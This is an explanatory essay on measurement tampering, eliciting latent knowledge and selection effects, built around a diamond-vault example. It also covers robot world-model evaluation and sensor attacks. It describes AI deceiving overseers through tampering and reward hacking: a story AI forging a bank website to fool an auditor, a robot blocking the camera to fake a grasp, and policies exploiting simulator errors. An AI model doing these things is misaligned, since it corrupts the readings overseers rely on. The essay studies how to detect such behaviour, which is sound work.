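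The thieves could also leave the camera alone and alter the signal path, for instance by having the recorder save yesterday's footage under today's date. The charges on the camera's chip would then be correct, but the bits in the recorder's memory wouldn't match them. In a simulation, the owner can ignore the recording and read the charges directly, which a real security guard can't do. A virtual camera has no device in the simulated vault, so the thieves have no chip or cable to alter, but it would still show the replica as a diamond.

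Finally, the picture may contain evidence of the theft that the viewer misses, such as a reflection of the empty pedestal in a glass door. The viewer can also be a person inside the simulated world, whose report serves as the readout. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor who checks the company's account. In one story, the AI plans to forge the bank's website and lead the auditor to it with a fraudulent email. An honest auditor would then report that the simulated bank balance was fine when it was too low.

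Looking more carefully helps only when the evidence is in the picture. If the owner overlooked a reflection, a second look might find it. If the thieves emptied a hidden drawer or installed a good screen, the picture is the same as if the diamond were safe, so any viewer who would trust it when the diamond is safe will also trust it after the theft.

### A vault written in code

Roger and colleagues also built the diamond's vault as a short Python program. The vault is a list that initially contains a "Diamond" object. Code for a protector and a robber runs, and then three instruments take readings of the vault. One gives the greatest shine of any object in the vault, another the greatest hardness, and the third prints a description of the contents, which should include the word "Diamond".

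In one example from Roger and colleagues, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains, which passes the unaltered hardness test. The protector's code has overwritten the functions that measure shine and print the description, so that both always indicate a diamond. All three instruments therefore report a diamond in a vault that has none. The researchers call such a case a fake positive.

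Anyone with access to this program's memory can check whether the diamond is there by writing one line of code that searches the list for a "Diamond" object. In a learned simulation with unlabelled variables, writing that line would require ontology identification.

### The theft is in the state but not in the picture

Christiano and colleagues argue that a model that correctly predicts a misleading image must in some sense represent what makes it misleading. After a complicated plan, the camera could show almost anything. A screen in front of the lens might be crooked, blank, or playing the wrong footage. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond, the model has to take account of the screen and what is on it. They add that such scenes look normal only because somebody did extra work to make them look that way, and the prediction has to account for that work.

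A full simulation computes the whole vault from one moment to the next, so the thieves lift the diamond at a definite step. The state *s* then includes the empty pedestal, but the sensor map discards that information when it produces the reading.

The argument is weaker for a model that learned only to predict pictures. Once the screen is up, the picture depends on the screen, not the diamond. The model has to represent the screen, but it could predict the later frames correctly without representing whether the thieves then took the diamond. The diamond matters to its predictions again only if a later frame depends on it, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of a robber's fake screen that rips after the robber has gone.

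A thorough enough deception might never be discovered this way. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), required entrants to allow for a case in which a convincing simulation has replaced everything the camera and actuators were connected to. No further action would reveal a problem. A predictor trained on pictures would need to represent the substitution, but it might not need to represent the diamond at all. ARC was looking for methods that work in the worst case and acknowledged that such cases may never come up in practice.

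### Two ways to answer a question about the diamond

If the state contains the answer, training might produce a component that extracts it. Christiano and colleagues call such a component a reporter. Two reporters that training might produce are the direct translator and the human simulator.

The direct translator answers the diamond question with F(*s*). The human simulator answers with J(*h*(*s*)), because it uses only the footage so far, the plan and the predicted picture, and none of the predictor's other computations.

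The training examples have to be cases that people can judge. Developers might let a weak AI run the building, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and have people label what happened. If they collect 10,000 cases and every label is correct, both reporters score 10,000. If people misjudged 20 cases from the footage, the direct translator's answers differ from those labels and it scores 9,980, while the human simulator makes the same mistakes and still scores 10,000.

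Adding harder cases seems a natural fix. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the building, try to fool other viewers, and then label each case by what really happened. In their example, the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the viewers consider only flaws 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that all is well. A reporter that imitates these viewers gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

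However, a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer, one who checks for all hundred flaws, also gets a perfect score. It fails later, when a stronger AI exploits something that isn't on anyone's list, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. People can't supply examples of such tricks because they would have to understand them to label them.

Roger and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on easy cases, where the instruments always agreed with the truth, would work on hard ones. They measured how often a detector ranked a real success above a fake positive. On the stories about auditors, detectors trained this way did worse than chance, so they tended to rank the fakes higher. A detector trained on the true answers was close to perfect on the same stories, so the model could evidently learn the distinction, but it didn't learn it from the easy cases.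 The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, and other methods they tried did better than this one.

Developers could also favour a reporter for how it reaches its answers. The predictor computes the picture last, so a penalty for relying on late variables should count against the human simulator, which needs the picture. The direct translator could answer "gone" as soon as the predictor had computed the theft. But Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point answers sooner than the direct translator.

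A person who reads a simulated camera has the same problem, even though there is no reporter to train. Like the human simulator, that person draws a conclusion from the picture alone and ignores the rest of the state.

### Choosing the plan with the best picture

How often this method fails depends on how the owner came by the plan. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible plans. Of these, 1,000 keep the diamond and produce a good picture, 100 lose it and fake a good picture, and the rest lose it in plain view. If the owner picks at random among the plans with good pictures,

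P(diamond safe | good picture) = 1,000 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 91%.

Now suppose the owner insists on a perfect picture, without a flicker or a shadow out of place. Plans that really protect the diamond involve alarms, guards and slamming doors, so perhaps only 10 of the 1,000 produce one. A screen in front of the lens plays clean footage whatever happens in the room, so all 100 fakes do. Then

P(diamond safe | perfect picture) = 10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%.

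Both calculations use the same camera and simulation. The reading means something different in each because of how the owner used it to choose, and this change in meaning is the selection effect.

The same thing can happen when the owner's standards stay fixed but the search gets longer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exact formulas for systems that generate many candidate answers and submit one that a checker prefers. They carry over directly to the vault. Let *g* = 0.0011 be the chance that a random plan has a good picture, and let *q* = 0.00011 be the chance that it has a perfect one. If the owner examines *N* random plans and takes any with a good picture, the chance of ending up with a safe diamond is

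(10/11) × (1 − (1 − *g*)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance of finding a good picture at all, and 10/11 is the share of good pictures that are honest. If the owner takes the plan with the best picture instead, the chance is

(1/11) × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ) + (1 − *q*)ᴺ − (1 − *g*)ᴺ.

The first term covers searches that find a perfect picture, which is accurate one time in eleven. The remaining terms cover searches that find good pictures but no perfect ones, and in this example the good pictures are all accurate.

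| Plans examined | Diamond safe if the owner takes any good picture | Diamond safe if the owner takes the best picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 57% |
| 2,500 | 85% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 9% |

An owner who chooses any good picture benefits from every extra plan, up to a ceiling of 91%. An owner who chooses the best picture benefits from searching up to about 2,400 plans, but searching more does harm, and this owner is no better off with 100,000 plans than with 100.

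This result assumes that the fakes have the best pictures. Iyengar points out that top-scoring candidates can be more or less reliable than the average accepted one, and that finding out which requires data. If 500 honest plans and one fake had perfect pictures, a perfect picture would be right 99.8% of the time. There is reason to expect top-scoring plans to be less reliable in the vault, because an honest plan has to protect the diamond and produces its picture as a by-product, while a fake only has to get the picture right.

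### Evidence from searches with imperfect checks

The same arithmetic applies when a language model retries a problem until an answer passes a test. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with programming problems whose tests don't cover every case. More attempts can't lower the probability that the test will pass a wrong program, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power one uses. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

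In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether passes become less reliable as problems get harder. They had human experts recheck mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had passed. The experts found that 28% of passes were false where the model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. The checker was the same throughout, but genuine successes became rarer as the problems got harder, so false ones made up more of the passes.

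The vault follows the same pattern. If it were harder to protect, and only 100 of the million plans kept the diamond while another 100 faked a good picture, the diamond would be safe in half the cases where the picture looked good. The owner is most likely to want a simulation's help with a vault this hard to protect.

Having another AI judge the results may not reveal the problem. Rao and colleagues also had two language models recheck the passes. In the hardest group, the experts rejected 49% of the passes, while one model rejected 24% and the other 13%.

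In a robotics example, a search found a blind spot in a simulated camera's view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training simulated robots without writing down a goal. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to the desired behaviour. The system inferred a reward from their choices and trained the robot to earn it. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

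The simulator had the positions of the gripper and the object, and comparing them would have shown that the robot was holding nothing. But the evaluators had only a flat picture, which doesn't show how far apart two things are along the line of sight. Training strengthened whatever movements people preferred on screen, so the robot could arrive at this trick without any notion of being watched. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. This worked because someone had noticed the trick and knew that the picture lacked depth information.

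### Siren worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described the same danger for people who choose between whole simulated futures. He used the term "siren world" for a future that is extremely attractive under inspection but conceals something terrible. His thought experiment starts with a malicious AI whose only power is to decide which futures people see. The AI designs one that passes every check its viewers will think of, and hides the harm in the parts they won't check.

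A search can find a future that looks appealing but hides something terrible, even without a malicious designer. If such a future is possible, a search through all possible futures for the most appealing one may find it. Armstrong used "marketing world" for a future that ranks highest because everything in it serves to impress the inspector, whether or not it hides anything terrible. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because the search then looks for futures that pass those checks too.

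Genuinely good futures are probably far more common than siren worlds, which need both the harm and the machinery to hide it, but choosing the future that looks best can still fail. In the vault example, honest plans outnumber fakes ten to one, and choosing the best picture still usually fails, because the result depends on the mix of honest and fake plans among the top scorers.

A better objection is that a very high score for appearance doesn't necessarily make a future worse than other acceptable futures. If appearance and quality were unrelated among the futures that pass inspection, the most impressive one would be as good, on average, as one picked at random. The warning about siren worlds and the 9% figure therefore both depend on the assumption that the best-looking candidates include a disproportionate number of fakes. The gripper example shows that a fake can score highest, but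 not how often this will happen.

Armstrong suggested settling for an acceptable future instead of the best one, or searching a much smaller set. In the vault, taking the first plan with a good picture raises the success rate from 9% to 91%. For the smaller set, he imagined 25 yes-or-no decisions, which lead to 2²⁵ futures, or about 34 million. If one future in a trillion is a siren world, the chance that this set contains any is about 0.003%. But if fakes are as common as in the vault, at one in 10,000, the set contains about 3,400 of them. A small search is safe only if fakes are rare, so Armstrong required that none of the 25 decisions switch on an AI that would itself work to pass the inspection.

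### When to trust a reading

A good reading is strong evidence that the diamond is safe when no powerful search chose the plan for its reading and nothing in the simulated world has a reason to fake that reading. Suppose the owner picked a single plan on other grounds and gives it an 80% chance of keeping the diamond, which is odds of 4 to 1. The picture will be good 90% of the time if the diamond is safe, but perhaps one time in a thousand if an accident destroys it, because a fire or a collapsed ceiling is usually visible and a damaged camera usually produces a blank image. A good picture therefore multiplies the odds that the diamond is safe by 0.9/0.001 = 900, raising them to 3,600 to 1.

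If thieves fake a good picture in 60% of the cases where the diamond is lost, the same picture multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. That makes them 6 to 1, or about 86%. The owner started at 80%, so they have learned very little from the camera.

Even if no thief tampers with the instrument, its owner needs to know how it behaves when it breaks. A camera whose image freezes will keep showing a diamond after the diamond is gone. A wind gauge jammed at zero is dangerous for the same reason, because a working gauge also reads zero on a calm day.

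It can also be hard to tell whether a search has taken place. An owner who simulates a dozen plans and keeps the best has run a small search. An AI that proposes just one plan may have compared a million first, or may have learned during training to produce plans whose simulated pictures look good. In either case, the selection effect is fully present even though the owner has looked at only one picture.

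Some uses of simulated instruments meet both conditions. An engineer who simulates one bridge design and reads a strain gauge on it can reasonably trust the reading, because the design wasn't selected for that reading and nobody profits from a false one. If the engineer instead has a program try 100,000 designs and keep the one with the lowest reading, that design may bend everywhere except under the gauge. The SmartVault fails both conditions, since it picks plans by their predicted pictures and guards against people who would profit from a false picture.

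## Robot simulators that predict camera images

Robotics researchers already judge plans by simulated camera images. A robot policy is a program that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and returns movements for the arm. Testing a policy on a real robot is slow, partly because somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. Hand-written physics simulators are faster but handle soft objects and complex contact poorly. Several groups therefore train a video model on robot recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show given the arm's movements. The researchers then count how often the predicted video ends in success. This is much like reading the SmartVault's simulated camera, except that the researchers can check their readings against real outcomes.

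### From one photograph to a success rate

A test begins with a real image of the scene from each of the robot's cameras. The policy receives these images and the instruction, and returns a short series of movements. The video model uses the same images and the movements to generate the next few frames. The last generated frames then go back to the policy as if they had come from real cameras, and the cycle repeats, so the policy sees only generated images after the first round. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) included tasks, most of which took more than 80 of these rounds.

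A person or a model then has to decide whether the robot in the finished video succeeded. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used GPT-4o, which can read images as well as text, to judge this from a sample of the frames and a description of the task. They later renamed their system WorldGym. Other groups use human judges. Repeating the test from many starting scenes gives a predicted success rate.

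Quevedo and colleagues want the average of R(*s*, *g*), which is 1 if the final state *s* of the scene meets the goal *g* and 0 otherwise. Because they can't access the true state of the world with a real robot, they instead calculate the average of R̂(*o*₀, …, *o*ₜ, *g*), where the *o*'s are images and R̂ is GPT-4o's verdict on them. R corresponds to F, and R̂ to the vault owner's judgement J.

A simpler version leaves out the cycle. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their model, HF-WM, the movements each policy had already made on a real robot, and used it to predict only the video. This test is easier because a mistake in an early frame can't lead the policy to choose a different movement.

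### No separate state behind the picture

Like other predictors that output only camera data, these video models have no separate, labelled state. They compute new frames from earlier frames and the robot's movements, so if a video shows a carrot in a bowl, the model has no variable for the carrot's position that the video could be checked against.

ProWorld also outputs the robot's own position and grip, because many policies need them to choose their next movement. But one part of the network predicts them from the video, and the part that generates the video doesn't use them. Agreement between the two outputs is therefore little evidence that the video is right, and the extra output doesn't cover the objects on the table. *PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler substitute, taking the last commanded position as the robot's actual position, which assumes that the arm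 went where the policy sent it.

Most errors in these systems are model-gap errors, which a more accurate model would avoid. For example, the video may show a successful grasp when the real gripper would have missed the object. None of the success-rate comparisons below included a policy that tried to mislead the cameras, so they measure this kind of prediction error rather than deliberately faked readings.

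### How closely predicted success matches real success

Two more systems differ mainly in their training data. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 hours of recordings that a robot collected by playing with objects, partly overnight with nobody present. One AI model proposed small tasks and another attempted them, so the recordings contain many slips, collisions and missed grasps. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing recordings and then trains its model further on altered movements. It compares the model's predictions with a physics simulator instead of a real robot, and human judges decided which videos showed success.

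| Study | Comparison | Agreement with true success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 18 policies, each with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts | Correlation 0.88 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 policies on the same 90 sessions, 540 evaluations in all | Correlation 0.98, average error 2.4 points |
| Li and colleagues | 24 combinations of task, policy and setting, 10 attempts each | Correlation 0.96, average error 7.1 points |
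| Wang and colleagues | 12 pairings of a policy with a task | Correlation 0.95 |
| Ma and colleagues | 1 policy on 3 two-armed tasks | Average error 12.0 points |

These are good results, but a correlation depends on how much the policies differ from each other. Suppose each predicted success rate equals the real rate plus an unrelated error. If the real rates have standard deviation *D* and the errors have standard deviation *E*, the correlation is

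*D* / √(*D*² + *E*²).

With *D* = 25 percentage points and *E* = 10, the correlation is 0.93. If the policies are similar in quality, so that *D* = 5, the same simulator's correlation is only 0.45. Yin and colleagues deliberately trained their policies on demonstrations of varying number and quality, which produced a wide range of success rates. Their result shows that the simulator can be used to tell good policies from bad ones, but is weaker evidence that it could be used to pick the best of several good ones. HF-WM did make fine distinctions. Its ranking differed from the real one only by tying two policies whose real totals differed by one success.

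Correlation also ignores errors that raise every score. Before Wang and colleagues added recordings of failures to ProWorld's training data, its predictions already had a correlation of 0.93 with real results. But the line that best fitted them was

predicted rate = 0.76 × real rate + 18.4 points,

so a policy that never succeeded in reality would have appeared to succeed about 18% of the time. The extra recordings reduced this to about 11%.

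A simulator can predict the overall success rate accurately and still get many individual attempts wrong. Li and colleagues tested 240 attempts, 96 successful and 144 failed. Ctrl-World, an earlier video model that several of these groups use for comparison, showed 26 of the failures as successes and 13 of the successes as failures. DreamTrue showed 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. These errors almost cancel, so DreamTrue's overall success rate was off by only 0.4 points even though it got 23 attempts wrong. Its average error over the 24 combinations was 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World.

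When a video from DreamTrue showed a success, the success was real 85 times out of 97 (88%). For Ctrl-World, it was real 83 times out of 109 (76%). Someone with a single plan and a single video needs this rate to judge whether an apparent success is real. As in the vault example, the rate would be lower for a harder task. If DreamTrue kept the same error rates on a task that a policy really completes one time in twenty, only about 36% of its apparent successes would be real.

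Video models can also underestimate how often a robot succeeds. When Ma and colleagues tested Ctrl-World on sorting cubes, it predicted an 11.5% success rate, but the real robot succeeded 83.3% of the time. Over three tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 63.2 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for PiL-World. A judge is unlikely to see success in a video that becomes unrealistic halfway through. People who watched the videos marked the first obvious hallucination an average of 41.5% of the way through Ctrl-World's videos and 70.1% of the way through PiL-World's.

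Quevedo and colleagues found that their simulator ranked policies in the right order, but underrated movements like those in its training data and overrated unfamiliar ones. This is awkward for anyone choosing between plans, because a wide search will turn up many unfamiliar plans that the simulator overrates.

### Why failed grasps appear to succeed

Yin and colleagues trained video models on recordings made by people and found that the most common error was what they call "hallucinated success". Typically, a gripper misses an object, but the next frames show the object rising with it. The usual explanation is that most robot recordings are demonstrations by skilled operators, which nearly always succeed.

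Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explain why such recordings leave room for the error. Suppose that in every situation *x* the recordings contain only one action, π(*x*). Take any predictor *f*(*x*, *a*) that uses both the situation and the action *a*. A second predictor,

*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)),

ignores the action completely but fits the recordings exactly as well. A model can therefore learn that cups rise when grippers come near them, and nothing in the data will count against it. The proof shows only that the data allow this, not that any particular model has learned it.

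Their measurements suggest that existing models come close to it. One model they tested scores how likely the robot is to succeed. After further training on the standard data, it gave a score above 0.5 to 80% of the action sequences that had failed when the researchers ran them. The average score was 0.605 for successful sequences and 0.602 for failed ones, so the model could barely tell them apart.

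To repair the model, the researchers kept the beginning of successful demonstrations and altered the rest. The robot might overshoot the object, grip too weakly, let go too early or tilt its wrist, by a small or large amount. Since a small change may not spoil the attempt, they ran every altered version in a physics simulator or on a real arm to see what happened. They then continued training the model on both the new failures and the altered attempts that still succeeded.

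Across four training runs, the share of failures scoring above 0.5 fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%. Xu and colleagues also repaired a video model for a real arm moving a cup. Before the repair, 27 of 30 predicted videos of failed attempts were closer to the recording of a success than to the recording of the failure, by a numerical measure of image similarity, compared with 10 of 30 afterwards.

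The type of failure in the training data made a large difference. In a matched comparison, training on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores of successes and failures, while training on 140 ordinary failures by a robot policy produced a gap of 0.014. An altered demonstration starts exactly like a successful one, so the model has to use the action to predict the different ending. However, the two sets also differed in when and how the robot failed, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that the shared beginning fully explains the difference.

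A model that predicts success less often isn't always better. On one set of tasks, the repaired model scored only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. The repair hardly improved the model, which had predicted failure just as often before. Even where the repair worked best, the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

Li and colleagues tried to correct hallucinated success without recording new failures. They altered the robot's movements, had their video model predict the resulting videos, and asked people to label visible defects, such as an object that rises after a missed grasp. They trained a judge on these labels, then trained the video model by rewarding it for videos in which the judge found few defects. In a separate test with 160 altered movement sequences, human viewers found faulty interactions in 48% of the model's videos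 before this reward training and 6% afterwards.

This method has a weakness relevant to faked readings, because the judge and the human viewers see only the video. Rewarding a model for videos that look right can improve its physics, but it can also train the model to make errors that the video doesn't show. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when something blocks the view, their system may produce or reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong.

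Tu and colleagues found a simple version of this problem. When they rewarded their model only for physical plausibility, it tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible motion that contradicted the robot's commands. Still scenes scored well because they contained little motion that could be implausible. Adding a second reward for following the commanded movements largely corrected this.

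### Facts that the camera cannot see

Even a perfectly predicted camera image omits some facts about the world. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests two such facts on a real robot arm. Its models predict a compressed internal state instead of video alone, and a separate classifier uses that state to classify the situation as safe or unsafe.

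In the first test, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The training labels came from an infrared camera, so they were correct even when the colour image did not show the temperature. A safety system that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of the 20 trials. One that also used infrared images lifted it every time.

The researchers then built a third version, which received only colour images but had to predict both colour and infrared images during training. It also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The model seems to have learned from the infrared images that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't detect heat from colour images alone.

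An ordinary accuracy score understated the problem. Let *Y* be the safe-or-unsafe label and *X* the image. Kim and colleagues estimated

(H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*),

where H measures uncertainty, so that the ratio is the share of the uncertainty about safety that the image removes. For colour images it was about 22%, and for infrared images about 80%. Yet a simple classifier using the colour images was right 87% of the time. A classifier can reach a figure like that by usually answering "safe" when most moments are safe. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%.

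The second test used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilled rice, but not whether the bottle contains any. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only a colour camera put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues compensated by making the colour-only system more cautious. They used the 50 known spills to set the predicted risk at which each system should stop pouring. This threshold was 2% for the colour-only system and 24% for the one with touch. Both systems then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, but the colour-only system also blocked pouring from an empty bottle 82% of the time, compared with 40% for the other. The method assumes that future spills will resemble the 50 in the sample,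 which fails if someone searches for plans that the system will allow.

Both tests show a readout gap without any tampering, as with the diamond in the closed drawer. Even a perfect forecast of the colour image would not show the temperature of the wax or the contents of the bottle.

### Training and searching against the simulator

The high correlations were measured on policies that other people had trained, or that the researchers had trained on demonstrations. Those policies had never practised in the simulator, so they could not have adapted to its mistakes. A policy trained inside the simulator can, because it earns reward whenever the simulated result looks good, even when the simulator is wrong. This is another case of the selection effect. The correlation formula supports the same conclusion, because *D* shrinks as a search discards the poor candidates, and more of the remaining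 difference in scores comes from error.

Yin and colleagues trained policies inside their video models and then tested them on a real robot. The policies were weak at first, having learned from only five to ten demonstrations. A separate network estimated task progress at each predicted moment, and the policy received a reward whenever the estimate rose. Training inside PlayWorld improved success rates on the real robot by up to 65%, and the policies learned to recover from mistakes that weren't in the demonstrations.

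Training inside a video model built only from human demonstrations was less successful. The model often failed to detect failures, and policies began to exploit this with movements that made little sense in reality but earned high reward in the simulation. Training became unstable and real success rates fell. In other runs, policies that had learned such movements still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that these movements belonged to situations that arose only in the simulator, so the real robot never used them.

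Training for too long also made policies perform worse on real robots, even as their simulated results appeared to improve. Small errors in predicted depth or contact can change whether an attempt succeeds in the simulator, and the policies gradually drifted towards attempts that succeeded only there. Yin and colleagues recommend checking progress on a real robot and stopping early, or keeping the policy close to its original behaviour. Real-robot checks aren't possible for someone who wants to use a simulator to judge a plan before anyone carries it out.

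Smaller searches have had smaller effects. Tu and colleagues had a policy propose four possible movements at each step, predicted a video for each, and carried out the movement whose predicted result looked best. Over 90 tasks in a physics simulator, this raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%. Xu and colleagues also tried picking the best of several candidates and found no statistically reliable benefit. A policy that chooses among four similar movements has little chance to exploit the simulator or to benefit from it.

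The tricks in Yin and colleagues' experiments exploited prediction errors, so a camera watching the real robot would have shown the failure. When OpenAI's robot placed its gripper in front of an object, it only appeared to grasp it, and even an accurate simulation of that camera would show the same false grasp. Better training data can remove the first kind of trick, which makes camera blind spots a larger share of the remaining ways to earn reward without doing the task. PlayWorld predicts three camera views together, including one from the robot's wrist, so if the gripper hides an object from one camera, another may still show that the gripper is empty.

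## Whether more sensors restore reliability

A general remedy for fallible sensors is to use more of them, as when the owner adds a second camera angle. Suppose each sensor in the vault misses a theft 10% of the time, and the misses are independent. Two sensors will both miss a theft 1% of the time, and three will all miss it 0.1% of the time. Under these assumptions, a few mediocre sensors can detect thefts as reliably as one good sensor.

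But sensors can also fail together. A common cause is a single event that makes several sensors wrong at once, such as a break-in at the computer that stores all their readings. Let *c* be the chance that a theft involves an event of this kind, and let *m* be the chance that a sensor misses a theft on its own. After a theft, all *k* sensors report a diamond with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ. If the diamond is as likely to be gone as present before anyone looks, and the sensors always read "present" when it is there, then

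P(gone | *k* good readings) = (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ) / (1 + *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ).

With *m* = 10%, a common cause in just one theft in a hundred makes a large difference:

| Sensors, all reading "present" | Chance the diamond is gone, no common cause | Chance the diamond is gone, *c* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 1.95% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.09% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.99% |

Without a common cause, each extra sensor makes the risk about ten times smaller. If a common cause is possible, the risk can't fall below *c*/(1 + *c*), or 0.99%, and with six sensors it is already very close to that limit. A seventh sensor would lower the risk by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, whereas halving the chance of a common cause would halve the risk.

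A search that picks plans for their readings raises the floor through the selection effect. If the search is *w* times as likely to pick a given plan that uses the common cause as it is to pick a given honest plan, then *wc* replaces *c* and the floor becomes *wc*/(1 + *wc*). With *w* = 10, the floor is 9.1%, so six sensors are hardly better than one was before. In the earlier vault example, every fake produced a perfect picture but only one honest plan in a hundred did, so *w* = 100 and the floor is 50%.

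### Agreement that is too good to be true

The formula assumes that sensors never raise a false alarm. If they sometimes do, a long run of agreement can be a sign that something is wrong. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this for police identity parades. In its model of a properly run parade, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% if not. In a badly run parade, the figure is 90% either way. If 1% of parades are badly run and guilt starts at even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

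The same thing happens in the vault if each sensor wrongly reads "gone" 20% of the time when the diamond is there. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that the diamond is gone falls from 12% after one "present" reading to 2.1% after three, then rises to 8.5% after ten and 46% after twenty. If the diamond is there and nobody has tampered with the sensors, twenty of them would usually give about four false alarms, and all twenty would read "present" only about 1% of the time. An owner who requires all twenty to read "present" therefore rejects most plans that leave the sensors alone and keeps the plans that spoof them. Checking for the usual number of false alarms would help against a careless thief, but a careful one could fake those too.

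### How many corrupted sensors an owner can outvote

Control engineers study a version of this problem in which an attacker has taken over some of the sensors and nobody knows which. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved exactly how many corrupted sensors an owner can tolerate when the system is linear. The state is a list of numbers *s*ₜ that changes by a known rule, and the sensors' readings *y*ₜ depend on it:

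*s*ₜ₊₁ = *As*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *Cs*ₜ + *e*ₜ.

The matrix *C* is the sensor map, with one row per sensor, and *e*ₜ is whatever the attacker adds. It is zero for every untouched sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout. An owner who takes *j* rounds of readings can always recover the state despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if

|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*ʲ⁻¹*z*)| > 2*q* for every *z* other than zero,

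where supp(*v*) is the set of positions at which *v* isn't zero.

*z* is the difference between two possible states, and the left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between them at some point. If only 2*q* sensors would differ, the attacker can make *q* of them behave as if the other state were the true one. Then *q* sensors support each state, and the owner can't tell which group is uncorrupted. If more than 2*q* would differ, most of them are uncorrupted. Since the count can't exceed the total number of sensors, the owner can never tolerate having half or more of them corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems reach this limit, so a system can usually tolerate one corrupted sensor out of three, or four out of ten.

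*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) gives a numerical example with three sensors, which can be pictured as tracking a cart that moves along a rail at a constant speed. The first sensor shows the cart's present position, the second its position in one second, and the third its position in two seconds. The cart starts at 1 metre and moves at 2 metres per second, so the correct readings are 1, 3 and 5, and a second later 3, 5 and 7. Two successive readings from any one sensor are enough to determine the starting position and speed. Any two different states therefore produce different sequences of readings on all three sensors, and the condition holds for *q* = 1 (3 > 2) but not for *q* = 2 (3 < 4).

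If an attacker adds 3 to the present-position sensor, it reads 4 and then 6, which implies that the cart started at 4 metres. The other two sensors both imply 1 metre, so a majority vote still gives the right answer. If the attacker also adds 3 to the two-second sensor, that sensor reads 8 and then 10, which also implies 4 metres, and the majority vote gives the wrong answer. In Liu's version, the attacker adds 3 to one sensor and 2 to the other, so the three sensors imply starting positions of 4, 3 and 1 metres, and nothing in the readings shows which is right.

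Liu describes the state as correctable even when an attacker controls more than half the sensors. This only seems to contradict the limit, because the theorem behind it merely guarantees that the true state is on a list of candidates. Liu concedes that if the true state appears on the list just once, nobody can pick it out. Liu's remedy is to add enough sensors that the true state appears more than once, which works as long as the corrupted sensors don't also agree on a false state.

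The optimal method in Fawzi and colleagues' paper chooses the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors. This is sensible only if the owner has some reason other than the readings to think that few sensors are corrupt. The 2026 survey *Sparsity in control problems* explains why extra sensors don't remove the need for such a reason. Every new sensor adds an equation, but it also adds an unknown if an attacker might control it.

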